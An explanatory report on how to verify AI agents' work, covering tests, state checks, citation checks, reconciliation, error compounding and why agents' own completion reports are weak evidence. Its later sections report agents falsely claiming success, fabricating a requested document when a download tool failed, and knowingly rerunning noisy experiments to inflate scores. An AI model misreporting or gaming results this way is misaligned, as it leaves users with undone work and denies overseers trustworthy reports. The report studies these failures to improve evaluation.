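# How to tell whether an AI agent has succeeded: tests, system state, citations and reconciliations

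## Agents, environments and what counts as a check

An AI agent is a language model, the kind of system behind ChatGPT and Claude, that works on a task over many steps by calling tools and reading their results. A tool may run a command on a computer, query a database, fetch a web page or send a payment. The agent's environment is whatever it acts on and reads from, such as a code repository, a customer database or a folder of spreadsheets. The model only produces text, so a layer of software around it, called the harness, runs the tool calls, returns the results and controls when the run ends.

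Companies use agents to repair software, answer customers, research questions and handle accounts. Somebody needs a way to check whether the work is right, and the agent needs one too, to choose its next step.

### The loop

Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, is a typical case. *Unrolling the Codex agent loop* (Bolin, 2026) describes how it runs. The harness combines the user's request with standing instructions in a prompt and sends it to the model. The model replies with either a message for the user or a request for a tool call, such as listing the files in a folder. If it requests a tool call, the harness runs the tool, appends the output to the prompt and queries the model again. This repeats, sometimes for hundreds of tool calls, until the model replies with a message for the user.

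Kwok, Li and colleagues (2026) write the same cycle as a formal decision process in *LLM-as-a-Verifier*. At step $t$ the agent observes a state $s_t$ and takes an action $a_t$, and the environment moves to a new state $s_{t+1}$ with a probability that depends on the task, the old state and the action. A whole run is the sequence $(s_1, a_1, \ldots, s_H, a_H)$. For a language-model agent, the "state" is the history of the interaction so far. If the customer database changed an hour ago, the change can't affect what the agent does next until a tool call reads it. *Building effective agents*, a guide from Claude's developer, Anthropic, accordingly describes "ground truth" from the environment at each step (tool results, the output of code) as crucial for judging progress.

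An agent's loop can end even if the work is wrong. In *VReAct*, Afoud and Wu (2026) ran a small model with 8 billion parameters on questions that take four linked look-ups to answer. Without checks in the loop, none of the 20 runs ended on its own. Ten stopped at a cap of 12 steps. The other ten had no cap and kept calling the same tool until the provider refused further requests. Larger models did stop on their own in exploratory runs, but sometimes with a fluent answer that relied on a wrong intermediate step.

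### Outcome, record and report

A finished run leaves an outcome, a record and a report, which people mix up. The outcome is the state of the environment when the agent stops. The record (also "transcript" or "trajectory") is the log of every tool call, result and message. The report is the agent's closing message. Anthropic's *Demystifying evals for AI agents* gives the example of an agent that ends by saying it has booked a flight, where the outcome is whether a reservation exists in the database. If no reservation exists, the run is a false success.

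The record of a run is evidence about the outcome, but it is separate from the outcome. Kwok and colleagues compare two runs on a task that required the agent to make a slow database query faster without changing its result. Both runs produced a faster query. In one, the record shows that the agent waited the full five minutes for the original query to finish on the real database, then compared the two outputs. In the other, the agent built a new database, never tested equivalence on the real one, and failed the task. Someone who saw only the two fast queries would have trouble telling the runs apart. But a run with a tidy record can still produce a wrong result, and agents regularly find valid routes that nobody anticipated, which can make the record of a correct run look odd. Anthropic therefore advises grading what the agent produced over the path it took.

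### What makes a signal informative

A verification signal is an observation that bears on whether the task is complete and comes from something other than the agent's own claim. Examples include the output of a test run and a row in a payments table. The signal is informative only if it depends on the outcome, arises independently of the agent's claim, and can come out negative, though each of these conditions can fail in practice.

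A check often tests something narrower than the outcome people care about. In one of Afoud and Wu's runs, the agent was looking for the son of an Italian navigator. Its first three intermediate answers passed their checks because each was non-empty, of the right type and present in a retrieved paragraph. But the second answer named the wrong person, and the third, James Cook, followed from that mistake. No check tested whether the steps fitted together.

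A check can also mislead when doing nothing produces the right outcome. τ-bench, a set of simulated customer-service tasks, includes requests that an airline's agent should refuse, such as changing a non-refundable ticket. Zhu, Jin and colleagues (2025), in *Establishing Best Practices for Building Rigorous Agentic Benchmarks*, found that a trivial agent returning empty responses passed 38% of the airline tasks, more than an agent built on GPT-4o. They class this as a fault in the task as well as the scoring, because the database was already correct and so its final state was no evidence that the agent had read the fare rules.

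Checks vary in how independent they are of the work they check. *VerifierBench* (Yin, Chen and colleagues, 2026) asked agents to write programs that judge solutions to a task. One agent's program had a list of permitted tools that omitted a harmless read-only query. Before delivering the program, the agent tested it on a sample solution it had written itself. That solution didn't use the query either, so the test could not expose the gap. The program then rejected all nine valid solutions in the hidden test set.

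It is easy to accidentally build a check that cannot fail. While screening existing benchmarks, Yin and colleagues excluded 35 tasks from Terminal-Bench, a collection of command-line tasks, because the program that read the test output counted skipped tests as passes. A check that rejects everything is just as uninformative, though it looks strict and never accepts incorrect work.

### The check as a diagnostic test

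The arithmetic doctors use to interpret imperfect tests also applies to checks on an agent's work. The work is right or wrong, and a check passes or fails it. The counts below describe a hypothetical batch of 1,000 finished jobs, 700 of them right, and a check that fails 80% of the wrong jobs and 10% of the right ones.

| | Work is right | Work is wrong | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Check passes | 630 (correct passes) | 60 (false passes) | 690 |
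| Check fails | 70 (false rejections) | 240 (detected errors) | 310 |
| Total | 700 | 300 | 1,000 |

The detection rate is the share of wrong results that the check flags, here 240 of 300. The other 60 are false passes. The false rejection rate is the share of right results that the check flags, here 70 of 700. Both rates are calculated within a column, so they describe how the check behaves on results already known to be right or wrong. A person deciding whether to accept a job knows only its row, which is whether the check passed or flagged it. The pass reliability is the share of passed jobs that are right, here 630 of 690, or 91%.

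Bayes' rule gets from the columns to the row. Let $a$ be the share of work that is right before any check, $d$ the detection rate and $r$ the false rejection rate. Then

$$P(\text{right} \mid \text{pass}) = \frac{a(1-r)}{a(1-r) + (1-a)(1-d)}$$

If the same check is applied to a weaker agent that gets only 200 of 1,000 jobs right, it passes 180 right jobs and 160 wrong ones, so pass reliability falls to 53%. A pass multiplies the odds that the work is right by $(1-r)/(1-d)$, which is 4.5 for both agents. If $r = d$, the multiplier is 1 and a pass gives no information about whether the work is right. The requirement that the signal depend on the outcome therefore means that $r$ and $d$ must differ. The main score in *VerifierBench* amounts to $d - r$ in percentage points, so a program that passes every job gets zero, as does one that fails every job.

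*When Does Verification Pay Off?* (Lu, Teehan and colleagues, 2025) uses a more practical measure, the verifier gain, which is pass reliability minus the share of work that was right before the check. In the invented batches, the gain is 21 points for the stronger agent and 33 for the weaker one, whose passed work is still much less reliable.

The same arithmetic applies to a failed check. *Diagnostic testing in psychiatry* gives the example of a disease that affects one person in a thousand and a test that is 99% accurate for both sick and healthy people. Among 100,000 people, the test correctly flags 99 who are ill and wrongly flags 999 who are not. In *HALLMARK*, Kim, Brendel and Reizinger (2026) tested tools that look for fabricated or garbled references. At a realistic rate of 2% bad references, only about 16% of the references flagged by the most precise independent tool were actually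 bad. The tool catches 48% of bad references and wrongly flags 5% of good ones. On those figures, 99% of the references that pass are sound, only slightly more than the 98% that were sound before the check.

(The word "positive" causes trouble in this literature. Lu and colleagues use it for accepted work and Kim and colleagues for a flagged error, so a "false positive" may be bad work that got through or a good reference under suspicion. "False pass" and "false rejection" avoid the ambiguity.)

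False rejections are easy to overlook because they look like the agent's failure. Claude Opus 4.5 first scored 42% on CORE-Bench, a test of whether agents can reproduce published results. A researcher at Anthropic then found several faults in the set-up, including a grader that penalised 96.12 because it expected 96.124991…. After repairs, and with a less restrictive harness, the model scored 95%.

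### Feedback and verdict

The same check can give an agent feedback during the work, so that it can try something else, or help someone decide at the end whether to accept the work. Kwok and colleagues use one score both to track a running agent's progress and to pick the best of several finished runs.

The effects of false rejections and false passes depend on whether the check runs during the work or at the end. A false rejection during the work leads the agent to try again or change something that was already right, while one at the end throws away good work. A false pass during the work may stop the agent too early, but a later check can still catch this, whereas there may be no later check after a false pass at the end.

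It also helps to keep the checks an agent uses while working separate from the final check. An agent that edits a script until the tests pass will deliver a script that passes them, whether or not it is correct, so rerunning the same tests at the end adds little. *Automating ML for Science* (2026), which has agents try to improve on published machine-learning baselines, gives the working agent no access to the held-out test data. A separate agent computes the final score with a standard evaluator, never with code the working agent wrote. For coding agents, Anthropic recommends iterating on test results but having a person review whether the change suits the wider system.

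### Proof, self-critique and confidence

"Verification" can also mean formal proof, which shows that a program meets a written specification on every input the specification covers. The checks in this report take less effort and are weaker. Each judges one piece of work from one run. Afoud and Wu, who claim no formal guarantees for their checks, point out that a fixed rule will pass work containing any error the rule does not cover.

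In self-critique, a model reviews its own answer. Unless it calls a tool, it gets no new observations and has the same blind spots it had when writing the answer. Lu and colleagues measured the smallest verifier gains when models judged their own solutions and the largest when they judged solutions from an unrelated model family. So a judge model, a language model that decides whether another model's work is correct, can supply a verification signal, but the quality of that signal depends partly on how different the judge is from the agent.

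A confidence score is the model's own estimate of how likely its answer is to be right. It may help in choosing what to check first, but the model produces it without checking the environment again.

### One job, four signals

Suppose a small software company discovers that its billing script charges customers for both plans when they switch mid-month. One customer paid 180 dollars for March instead of 120. The company asks an agent to repair the script, refund the customer 60 dollars, write a memo, with sources, on how tax rules treat such refunds, and match March's payments to the bank statement.

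For the script, the signal comes from tests, which are short programs that run the script on chosen inputs and compare each bill with the expected one. A pass means only that those bills matched. If no test covers a customer who switches plans twice in a month, the script may pass and still overcharge that customer. Tests of the script also can't show whether March's overpayment was refunded.

After the agent issues the refund, a state check reads the payments system and looks for a completed refund of 60 dollars to the right customer. The check tests a postcondition, a statement that must be true of the system if the action worked. A check that reads only that one entry would miss a second refund that the agent sent because the first call seemed to time out. Under the checklist by Zhu and colleagues, state checks should also cover parts of the system that are irrelevant to the task, which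 would expose the duplicate. Even then, the check would miss a mistake in the request. If the company owed the customer 66 dollars including tax but the request said 60, a refund of 60 would pass.

For the memo, the check opens each cited source and compares its text with the sentence that cites it. A tax bulletin from before last year's reform could pass this check and still be out of date. The check also cannot catch a relevant rule that the memo leaves out.

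Reconciliation compares the company's ledger with the bank's statement, two records from different parties, and requires an explanation for every difference. It would expose the duplicate refund if the ledger shows one refund and the bank statement shows two. It would miss the bug that started the job, because the script billed 180 dollars, the customer paid 180, and both records agree on the wrong amount. *FinVerBench* (2026) documents the same limit in a rule-based checker of financial statements. The program caught every error in the links between statements, which it compares directly, but only 14.2% of errors in year-over-year figures. The size of an error made almost no difference, since the program catches any deviation in a relationship it compares and misses even very large ones elsewhere.

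## Why tasks with feedback from the environment suit agents

Developers often say that agents do best when the environment provides quick, inexpensive feedback on whether the last step worked. In its December 2024 guide to building agents, Anthropic named coding and customer support as two especially promising uses among its customers. Automated tests supply the feedback in coding, while in customer support, software can issue a refund or update a ticket and the customer can say whether that solved the problem. Several companies were charging only for solved cases, which shows that they trusted their agents, though a satisfied customer may still have received the wrong refund.

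The AI researcher Jason Wei gave a more general reason in *Asymmetry of verification and verifier's law* (2025): many tasks are much easier to check than to do.

Long tasks have many steps, and an uncorrected mistake in one can spoil the result. Running a test or querying a database gives the agent new information about whether it made a mistake, which rereading its own work does not. Checking usually takes far less effort than doing the task. If checks are also fast and the agent can discard a bad attempt, it can keep trying until something works. Each part of this argument holds for only some tasks.

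### Compounding errors

Suppose an agent makes a fatal mistake with probability $e$ at each step, independently of the other steps, and nothing corrects it. A task of $n$ steps then succeeds with probability $(1-e)^n$. At a 1% error rate, 100 steps succeed 37% of the time. If the agent catches and repairs a share $c$ of its mistakes, the error rate falls to $e(1-c)$, and

$$P(\text{success}) = \bigl(1 - e(1-c)\bigr)^n$$

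| Share of mistakes caught and repaired | Success over 100 steps | Success over 1,000 steps |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 37% | under 0.01% |
| 0.30 | 50% | 0.09% |
| 0.90 | 90% | 37% |
| 0.95 | 95% | 61% |

For small error rates the formula is close to $\exp(-ne(1-c))$, so an agent that repairs a share $c$ of its mistakes can take $1/(1-c)$ times as many steps as one that repairs none, at the same reliability. Repairing 30% allows 43% more steps, while repairing 95% allows twenty times as many. Mediocre feedback therefore adds little to the length of task an agent can handle.

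The table also holds only if checking never does harm. A false rejection can lead the agent to break a step that was right. If this happens with probability $b$ per right step, the error rate becomes $e(1-c) + (1-e)b$. With $c = 0.95$ and $b = 0.3\%$, success over 100 steps drops from 95% to 71%. Once $b$ passes about 1%, the agent would do better with no checks.

The main objection is that real mistakes are neither independent nor always fatal. An agent that opens the wrong file can then open the right one. Mistakes also cluster in hard jobs. If half of all jobs carry no risk of failure and the other half carry a 2% risk per step, the average risk is still 1% per step, but 57% of 100-step jobs succeed, compared with 37% if every job carried a 1% risk per step.

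OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) estimates how often the company's agents finish research tasks without human help. According to EconoTimes' *OpenAI Finds Coding Agents’ Estimated Success Rates Vary by Task* (2026), the October figure was 46% for tasks that would take a person two to four hours and 35% for tasks of four to eight hours. As a rough test, if every hour carried the same independent risk of failure, doubling the length would square the success rate, giving about 21% for the longer tasks. The March figures were 23% and 13%, and the same formula predicts about 5% for the longer tasks. Longer tasks therefore fail more often, but by much less than the formula predicts. The agents may be recovering from some of their mistakes, or the longer tasks that researchers hand over may be easier hour for hour, but the estimates can't distinguish between these explanations.

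### New information or a second look

*Large Language Models Cannot Self-Correct Reasoning Yet* (Huang and colleagues, 2023) reported that models struggled to improve their reasoning when they reviewed it without outside feedback, and sometimes made their answers worse. Two methods from earlier that year, CRITIC and Self-Debugging, instead based each revision on the output of a tool or a program. However, *Can Terminal Agents Trust Their Own Verification?* (Luo, Wei and colleagues, 2026) lists later methods, such as SCoRe, that train the model directly to check and revise its work. Some recent training of this kind has improved both checking and reasoning. Anthropic also recommends having one model call criticise another's draft in a loop, for work such as literary translation, if the criteria are clear and criticism demonstrably improves the text.

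An agent can catch slips by rechecking its own work, but it can't find out that way whether a customer has already had a refund. Luo and colleagues include a record of an agent completing a proof that $n + m = m + n$ in Coq, a program that checks mathematical proofs. In its first full attempt, the agent applied one of the proof's assumptions in the wrong direction. Coq stopped at line 13 and printed the two expressions that didn't match. The agent rewrote that part, ran Coq again and finished with a correct proof.

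Coq is an unusually good case, because it checks the whole proof whether or not the agent suspects a problem. In most environments the agent has to decide what to look at, so a misunderstanding can carry over from the work into the check. (Agents have a poor record at writing tests, as the section on test suites describes.)

Physical experiments have a similar weakness. *Autonomous Research Agents* (Ding, Nannapaneni and colleagues, 2026) discusses A-Lab, a robotic laboratory that synthesised dozens of inorganic compounds. Later scrutiny showed how far its successes depended on correctly identifying what it had made. Even so, a flawed measurement may be better than none. The survey also covers ChemCrow, a chemistry agent whose developers found that GPT-4 could not reliably tell correct outcomes from flawed ones when it graded the work.

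### Whether checking is easier than doing

A Sudoku can take an hour to solve and a minute to check. Instagram, another of Wei's examples, took teams of engineers years to write, but anyone can quickly see whether the site works.

He also gives examples of tasks that can take as much work to check as to do, or more. Checking the sum of two 900-digit numbers takes about as much work as adding them. Following someone else's data-processing code can take as long as writing it. Checking every statement in an essay may take longer than writing the essay. Anyone can propose a diet of bison and broccoli in a sentence, but finding out whether it is healthy would take years.

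The Instagram example is weaker than it looks, because a visitor can see that pages load and photos appear, but not whether the site leaks passwords or would survive ten times the traffic. Quick checks are much better at exposing faults than at ruling them out, since one bad output shows that a program is wrong, but showing that it is right means covering every input it might receive.

Wei points out that people can make checking easier by doing some of the work in advance. Anyone can mark a competition maths problem with an answer key, and a website that sets programming exercises can mark any solution in seconds if it has enough test cases. But somebody has to write the key or the tests. A benchmark reuses them for thousands of attempts, while the company with the faulty billing script has only one script to fix, and writing thorough tests for it could take longer than the repair.

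### Speed, cost and starting again

Willison (2025) quotes a post by Andrej Karpathy, another AI researcher, which says that for a model to practise a job, the environment must be resettable so that a new attempt can start, efficient enough to allow many attempts, and able to reward a good one. Wei lists five conditions that make a task easy to train on: people agree on what a good solution is, a check takes seconds, many checks can run at once, the result of a check closely tracks the quality of the solution, and solutions can be ranked as well as marked right or wrong.

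Both lists are about training, but most of their conditions also matter when an agent is working. An agent that gets a test result in two seconds can try a hundred repairs while another waits for a laboratory result. If results can be ranked, the agent can keep a change that helped only a little. Wei's favourite example is AlphaEvolve, a Google system that proposes programs, scores them automatically and builds on the best. He illustrates it with the problem of finding the smallest hexagon that holds eleven unit hexagons, which meets all five conditions.

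Ordinary jobs often fail the first of Karpathy's conditions. A programmer can restore yesterday's version of the billing script, but nobody can unsend an email or easily recover a refund sent to the wrong customer. Feedback on such actions arrives after the damage is done. Anthropic advises extensive testing in sandboxes, which are sealed-off copies where mistakes do no harm. These tests can miss failures that depend on conditions the copy doesn't reproduce. For example, if a simulated payments system never times out, testers won't discover that the agent sends a second refund when the first call seems to fail.

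### Ten agents at the command line

Luo and colleagues measured how well agents use available feedback. They ran ten models three times on each of the 89 command-line tasks in TerminalBench 2.1, using the same simple harness for all ten, with no standing instruction to verify finished work.

A benchmark score shows only whether the final state was right. To judge the agents' own checks, Luo and colleagues needed to know whether the work was right when the agent started checking it. They had three judge models read each record, without seeing the score, and find the tool call after which the agent first had a complete solution. The judges also classified the agent's next round of checks as showing an error, showing no error, or giving nothing usable. The researchers then started a fresh copy of the environment, replayed the recorded commands up to that call, and ran the official tests. About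 98% of these replays gave a valid result.

The labels are decent but imperfect. In 74% of the runs that all three judges labelled, they agreed exactly on where the first complete solution appeared. On 20 records that people had reviewed and corrected, the judges' accuracy ranged from 77% to 87%.

On average across the ten models, the agents checked 99.5% of their complete solutions. The checks showed an error in 61.4% of the wrong solutions, and the agents then repaired 49.4% of those. Solutions were wrong 92.7% of the time when a check showed an error, but right only 51.5% of the time when no check did.

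| Model | First solution right | Detection rate | Pass reliability | Detected errors repaired | Final result right |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-9B | 12% | 70% | 30% | 24% | 27% |
| Qwen3.6-27B | 32% | 63% | 54% | 55% | 57% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 41% | 49% | 56% | 68% | 77% |
| GPT-5.5 | 49% | 50% | 64% | 75% | 79% |
| Opus 4.8 | 49% | 58% | 67% | 71% | 78% |
| Average of all ten | 32% | 61% | 52% | 49% | 57% |

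Most of the low pass reliability comes from the low starting point. On average 31.9% of first solutions were right, and the checks passed 90.3% of the right ones and 38.6% of the wrong ones. Bayes' rule then gives

$$\frac{0.319 \times 0.903}{0.319 \times 0.903 + 0.681 \times 0.386} \approx 0.52$$

This is close to the measured 51.5%. The published figures are averages over models, so an exact match would be a coincidence. If 70% of first solutions had been right, the same checks would have given a pass reliability of about 85%.

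But the starting point is only part of the explanation. The odds that a solution was wrong rose by a factor of about 6 when a check showed an error, while the odds that it was right rose by a factor of only about 2.3 when a check showed none. This fits the earlier point that quick checks are better at exposing faults than at ruling them out.

The 51.5% doesn't measure the reliability of finished work, because the judges classified only the first round of checks and counted narrow ones. An agent that only confirmed that the output file existed got a pass. The judges also recorded an error as "detected" if a command's output visibly contradicted the task, even when the agent failed to notice, so some of the failed repairs may be failures to read the output.

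The smallest model has a higher detection rate than GPT-5.5, probably because its mistakes are cruder. A program that crashes at once is easy to recognize as wrong, while a stronger model's remaining mistakes are the kind that pass a first test. The stronger models are much better at repair, and across the ten models the correlation between repair rate and final accuracy is 0.98. That doesn't show that better repair causes better results, since a model that is good at writing solutions is likely to be good at fixing them.

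Multiplying the average detection rate by the average repair rate gives about 0.30, the second row of the compounding table. By model, the product ranges from 0.16 for Qwen3.5-9B to 0.41 for Opus 4.8. These rates describe whole solutions, so applying them to single steps is only illustrative, but they are far below the 0.95 that would give an agent decent odds of getting through a thousand steps.

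The agents' accuracy nonetheless rose by 25.4 points on average, from 32% to 57%, when they kept working after their first complete solution. Roughly 19 of those points came from repairing errors that the first checks exposed, an estimate made by multiplying out the rates for each model. Most of the rest presumably came from later checks and from further work on solutions that had passed the first time.

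### Checkable work and open-ended work

If feedback makes a task suitable for agents, they should do worse on tasks that provide less of it. AI research is a good field for testing this because it includes tasks with an automatic score as well as questions where even experts disagree about what would count as an answer.

Agents have done very well on the scored tasks. *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) cites evaluations in which agents beat expert humans at speeding up the training of small language models and at using a weaker model to train a stronger one. Ding and colleagues find that the research systems with the clearest successes pair a model that proposes ideas with a program that accepts or rejects them. Their examples include AlphaEvolve and systems that write machine-checked proofs.

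OpenAI's figures by kind of work fit the claim less well. EconoTimes gives an estimated success rate of 79% for monitoring training runs, the long computations in which a model learns, and 25% for writing the code that runs finished models for users. Programmers can test that code by comparing its outputs and timing it, so agents should do well on it if checkability determined success. Udinmwen (2026), in *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks*, sees a split between watching and building, which seems to explain the figures better. Monitoring a run mostly means reading an existing signal, whereas an agent has to write the code for running models before it can test it, and a failed speed test doesn't show how to make the code faster.

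*Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (Owen and Bye, 2026) describes a task that falls between the two kinds. The research group Epoch AI gave two models 3,000 hours of GPU time each to invent a training technique that beat a strong existing one. It compared their results with SDPO, a technique people had recently invented and neither model had seen. The agents could measure a result as a number, but they had no way to check in advance whether an idea was promising.

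GPT-5.6 Sol's method achieved 35% of SDPO's gain on a generous reading, and 15% after adjusting for how much it slowed training. Owen and Bye think the method was largely copied from earlier ones. Fable 5's method produced no improvement.

Both models had also rerun nearly identical experiments, which can make a useless method look good by chance. If scores vary between runs with standard deviation $\sigma$, the best of ten runs of a method that does nothing will on average land about $1.5\sigma$ above its true score. Being able to repeat experiments easily helps an agent when scores are steady, but when scores are noisy it also lets the agent raise its best score without improving the method. The records show that both models recognised this and went ahead anyway, which is likely a case of reward hacking, discussed in a later section. Owen and Bye had to check every result themselves.

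Kirgis and colleagues went further and gave agents research tasks with no numerical score to work towards. Two agents running on Opus 4.8 each received the central question of a different unpublished paper submitted to NeurIPS, a leading machine-learning conference. Each agent had six days and $3,000 for model use, plus computing credits. The papers' original authors then graded the results as conference reviewers would. The agents did all the engineering without human help, but their papers scored 2 and 1 out of 6, both clear rejections. A second attempt at one of the questions, with GPT-5.6 Sol in OpenAI's own harness, failed in nearly all the same ways.

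The grades cover only two papers, and the reviewers knew that an agent had written them and may have preferred their own approach. The runs themselves are more informative. As instructed, the agents sent their drafts to AI reviewers, which never recommended acceptance in dozens of rounds and raised many of the problems that the human reviewers later found. The agents responded by adding caveats. They had dropped their most ambitious aims within the first ten hours, never fundamentally changed course after that, and stopped with more than half the model budget unspent.

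So detection was good but repair was poor, a more extreme version of what Luo and colleagues found at the command line. The kind of feedback probably matters. Coq's error message gave the line and the two expressions that failed to match, so the agent had little to change and could check the fix in seconds. A reviewer who calls a result poorly justified may be just as correct, but fixing the problem could take a new experiment, a new dataset or a different question, and each would take hours to try. Both count as "feedback from the environment", but the argument for agents depends on feedback like Coq's.

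Open-ended work is also hard to check afterwards. Of the 24 research systems that Ding and colleagues examined, 83% released their code, but only 38% released the random seeds or execution records that others would need to reproduce a run. High scores on checkable tests don't guarantee good results elsewhere. *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) tested six models on real tasks from Epoch AI's own work. None met the standard Epoch expects of an employee, not even the two that top its index of AI capabilities.

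### Training as a rival explanation

Agents may do well on checkable tasks mainly because those tasks are easier to train on, rather than because agents get feedback while working. In reinforcement learning, a model attempts tasks, something scores the attempts, and training makes the high-scoring behaviour more likely. This is far easier where a program can give the score. Wei treats the ability to verify solutions as equivalent to the ability to build a training environment, and proposes a "verifier's law" that the ease of training AI on a task is proportional to how verifiable the task is. He expects AI to be much stronger on verifiable tasks than on others. On this view, agents are good at code because they practised on it in training, and the test results they see while working might add little.

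The terminal study offers some evidence that practice is not the whole explanation. If it were, an agent's first complete solution should be about as good as its last, but accuracy rose by 25 points within single runs, with no training in between. The comparison has no control group, so the extra time the agents had after their first solution could also explain the gain. A better experiment would let the same model keep working on the same task while the harness withheld the output of its commands.

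Luo and colleagues also trained three smaller models to use feedback. They had these models write first solutions and a stronger model take over to check and repair them, then trained the smaller models on the stronger model's checks and repairs. Success on the terminal tasks rose by 12.7 points on average, with about 5.5 points coming from better first solutions and 7.2 from larger gains after the first solution. Using feedback well is therefore partly a trained skill, and training it also improved the first attempts.

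Their comparison method, which trained the same models on complete runs by the stronger model, is better evidence for the rival view. The smallest model, Qwen3.5-9B, gained only 1.1 points on terminal tasks, and its success on SWE-bench Verified, a set of software repairs, fell from 62% to 36%. Programs score both sets of tasks, and the model could run commands and read the results in both, before and after training, so the drop didn't come from a loss of feedback.

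Familiarity with a method also does not guarantee that a model can reproduce its results. Owen and Bye tried Epoch's task on newer models whose training data had probably included the SDPO paper. GPT-6 Astra scored highest by partly rebuilding SDPO, without mentioning it, but still fell short of the original result. Fable 5.1 tried to implement SDPO and gave up after several negative experiments.

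If agents do well on these tasks mainly because they get feedback while working, adding a good checker to another task, such as processing insurance claims, should help at once. If they do well mainly because of their training, the checker will mostly help whoever trains the next model, and today's agent will keep failing the check. The repair rates in the terminal study suggest that a checker helps at once only if the model can already act on what the checker finds. On the same tasks, in the same harness, Qwen3.5-9B repaired 24% of its detected errors and GPT-5.5 repaired 75%.

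## Why an agent's own report is weak evidence

An agent that can't finish a job may still report that it has. *Advanced AI models are showing signs of laziness* (Nolan, 2026) relays a case from the computer scientist Stuart Russell. A user asked Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, to review and repair 80 files. The agent reported that all 80 were done and wrote up the results, but it had opened only 11. The story is second-hand, but several research groups have measured how often agents do this.

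### False success, honest failure and deception

A false success occurs when an agent reports that a task is done but the outcome shows that it isn't. In the billing example, the agent writes that the customer's 60-dollar refund has gone through, but the payments system contains no refund. If the agent instead writes that the payments system rejected the refund, it has failed honestly. The customer still has no refund, but anyone who reads the report knows there is work left to do.

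An agent can make an honest mistake about the subject matter and still report its work accurately. For example, it might open a tax bulletin, misread it and put the wrong rule in the memo. But if it also says it compared the rule with a second bulletin that it never opened, that claim would be false even if the rule were right.

Deception requires the agent to hide a failure it ran into. Guo, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Are Your Agents Upward Deceivers?*, write the condition as

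$$\Phi(R_f, g) > \Phi(\tau, g)$$

where $R_f$ is the final report, $\tau$ is what happened in the run, and $\Phi$ scores how fully each appears to achieve the goal $g$. An honest overestimate satisfies the inequality too, so the concealment has to come from the rest of their definition. In their example, a user asks for the World Health Organization's *World Malaria Report 2023* and the agent finds that its download tool is unavailable. It writes a document itself, saves it and reports that the download finished. When the requested document didn't exist online, the 11 models they tested made one up in 45% of runs on average.

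Other agents report false successes through carelessness, without being obviously dishonest. *Constructing Challenging Browser-Use Tasks by Controlled Environment Interventions* (2026) describes an agent built on Gemini 3.1 Pro that submitted a product return on a shopping site. The researchers had forged the success response, and the agent declared the task finished without checking the order's status.

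It is often impossible to tell from behaviour alone which kind of failure has occurred. In *Done, But Not Sure* (2026), some agents acting in simulated physical environments reported success after making no progress. They may have misjudged the scene or used the report as a default way to end the run. Someone deciding whether to accept the work can ignore the difference, but it matters to a developer. Making the agent look again might fix a misjudgement, but fixing concealment would probably require different training.

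### How often the report is false

*From Confident Closing to Silent Failure* (Advani, 2026) counts false successes in two existing collections of runs. The larger has 9,876 customer-service runs on τ²-bench, the successor to τ-bench. The agents were built on eight models, including Claude Opus 4.5 and GPT-5.2. The benchmark's software had already marked each run right or wrong from the final state of the database (see the section on system state).

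Advani then used lists of phrases to sort the 1,730 failures by their closing messages. "Has been processed" counted as a claim of success, while "I'm unable to" or a transfer to a human counted as an honest failure. Messages that matched both lists or neither counted as ambiguous.

| Setting | Runs | Failures | False success | Honest failure | Ambiguous |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Airline | 1,797 | 393 | 45% | 38% | 17% |
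| Retail | 4,029 | 895 | 47% | 28% | 24% |
| Telecom | 4,050 | 442 | 3% | 79% | 18% |

The percentages are shares of failures. False successes make up about 6% of all runs, or 616 runs. If every successful run also ended with a clear claim of success, such claims would be right 93% of the time, compared with the 82% of all runs that succeeded. So an agent's report is some evidence of success in this setting, mostly because some failing agents report that they failed.

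In the telecom tasks, the simulated customer can also act on the system and check the result. That may discourage false claims, but Advani treats this as a hypothesis because there were only 15 false successes and the telecom tasks differ from the others in other ways too. False successes made up 13% of failures for GPT-5.2 but 79% for Qwen3-Max-Thinking, which reasons at length before it answers. It tended to reason that the action should have worked instead of checking whether it had.

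Human labels agreed with the phrase lists on 91.5% of 200 sampled failures, but this agreement may not reveal a weakness in the lists. A run fails if any required part of the database is wrong, so it can also count as a false success when the agent truthfully reports a refund but gets another part of the request wrong.

Advani's other collection doesn't rely on phrase lists, because the agent itself records "success" or "fail" in a database. It comes from AppWorld, a set of tasks in simulated apps for email, payments, music and shopping. In 75.8% of the 1,879 failed runs with a recorded status, the agent had recorded "success". The agents used GPT-4o, GPT-4 Turbo, LLaMA-3 and DeepSeekCoder, models from 2024 that are well behind today's.

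The AppWorld counts also show that an agent's claim of success was weak evidence. The agents recorded "success" 2,014 times, and 1,425 of those claims were false. Only 29% of the runs recorded as successes were right, compared with 24% of all runs. All 454 admissions of failure were accurate, so the reports never rejected a successful run, but they detected only 24% of the failed runs. Advani excluded two other agent designs because they recorded "success" whenever they finished, which made their reports useless as a check.

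*Constructing Challenging Browser-Use Tasks by Controlled Environment Interventions* gives newer figures for browser agents, though researchers had altered the conditions to make the tasks harder. Four of the six agents that read pages as text declared completion in 99–100% of the altered runs, but 54–85% of the runs they declared complete had failed. Agents built on Opus 4.7 and Sonnet 4.6 declared completion in only about 65% of runs, but were wrong in 55% and 58% of those, respectively.

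One developer's small informal experiment produced a starker result. Two models each attempted four simple browser tasks, 20 times per task, and a program compared the final page with a condition set in advance. In 91 of the 160 runs, the agent failed but reported success, and it never reported failure. The rate of false success reports varied by task, from 0 of 40 for logging in to 39 of 40 for a task with controls that change on the page. When the developer cut off the login session midway, one of the models reported failure in 18 of 20 runs, perhaps because the login page reappeared and made the failure obvious.

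### Getting agents to admit failure

An agent may report success even when the failure is obvious. In *Failure-Transparent Agents*, Zhu, Xie and colleagues (2026) gave six models 100 requests, each with a tool result that plainly showed a failure, such as a missing attachment or a crashed test program. Under ordinary instructions, the models claimed success in 22.8% of their answers. Telling them to disclose the limitation cut this to 9.3%, and requiring a format with separate fields for status, evidence, limitation and next action cut it to 0.8%.

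The models made most of the false claims when a request forced them to choose between fixed answers or asked them to conceal the failure. Under ordinary instructions, three of the models falsely reported success 85% of the time when given forced-choice requests, but almost never when given neutral ones. Every tool in the experiment failed, so the results can't show whether the stricter format would also make agents doubt work that had succeeded.

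Giving the agent a way to report failure helps in some cases. In a test by Guo and colleagues, a failure-reporting tool reduced unreported failures from 92.5% to 25% when the agent's file reader was broken, but only from 97.5% to 87.5% when the download tool was missing.

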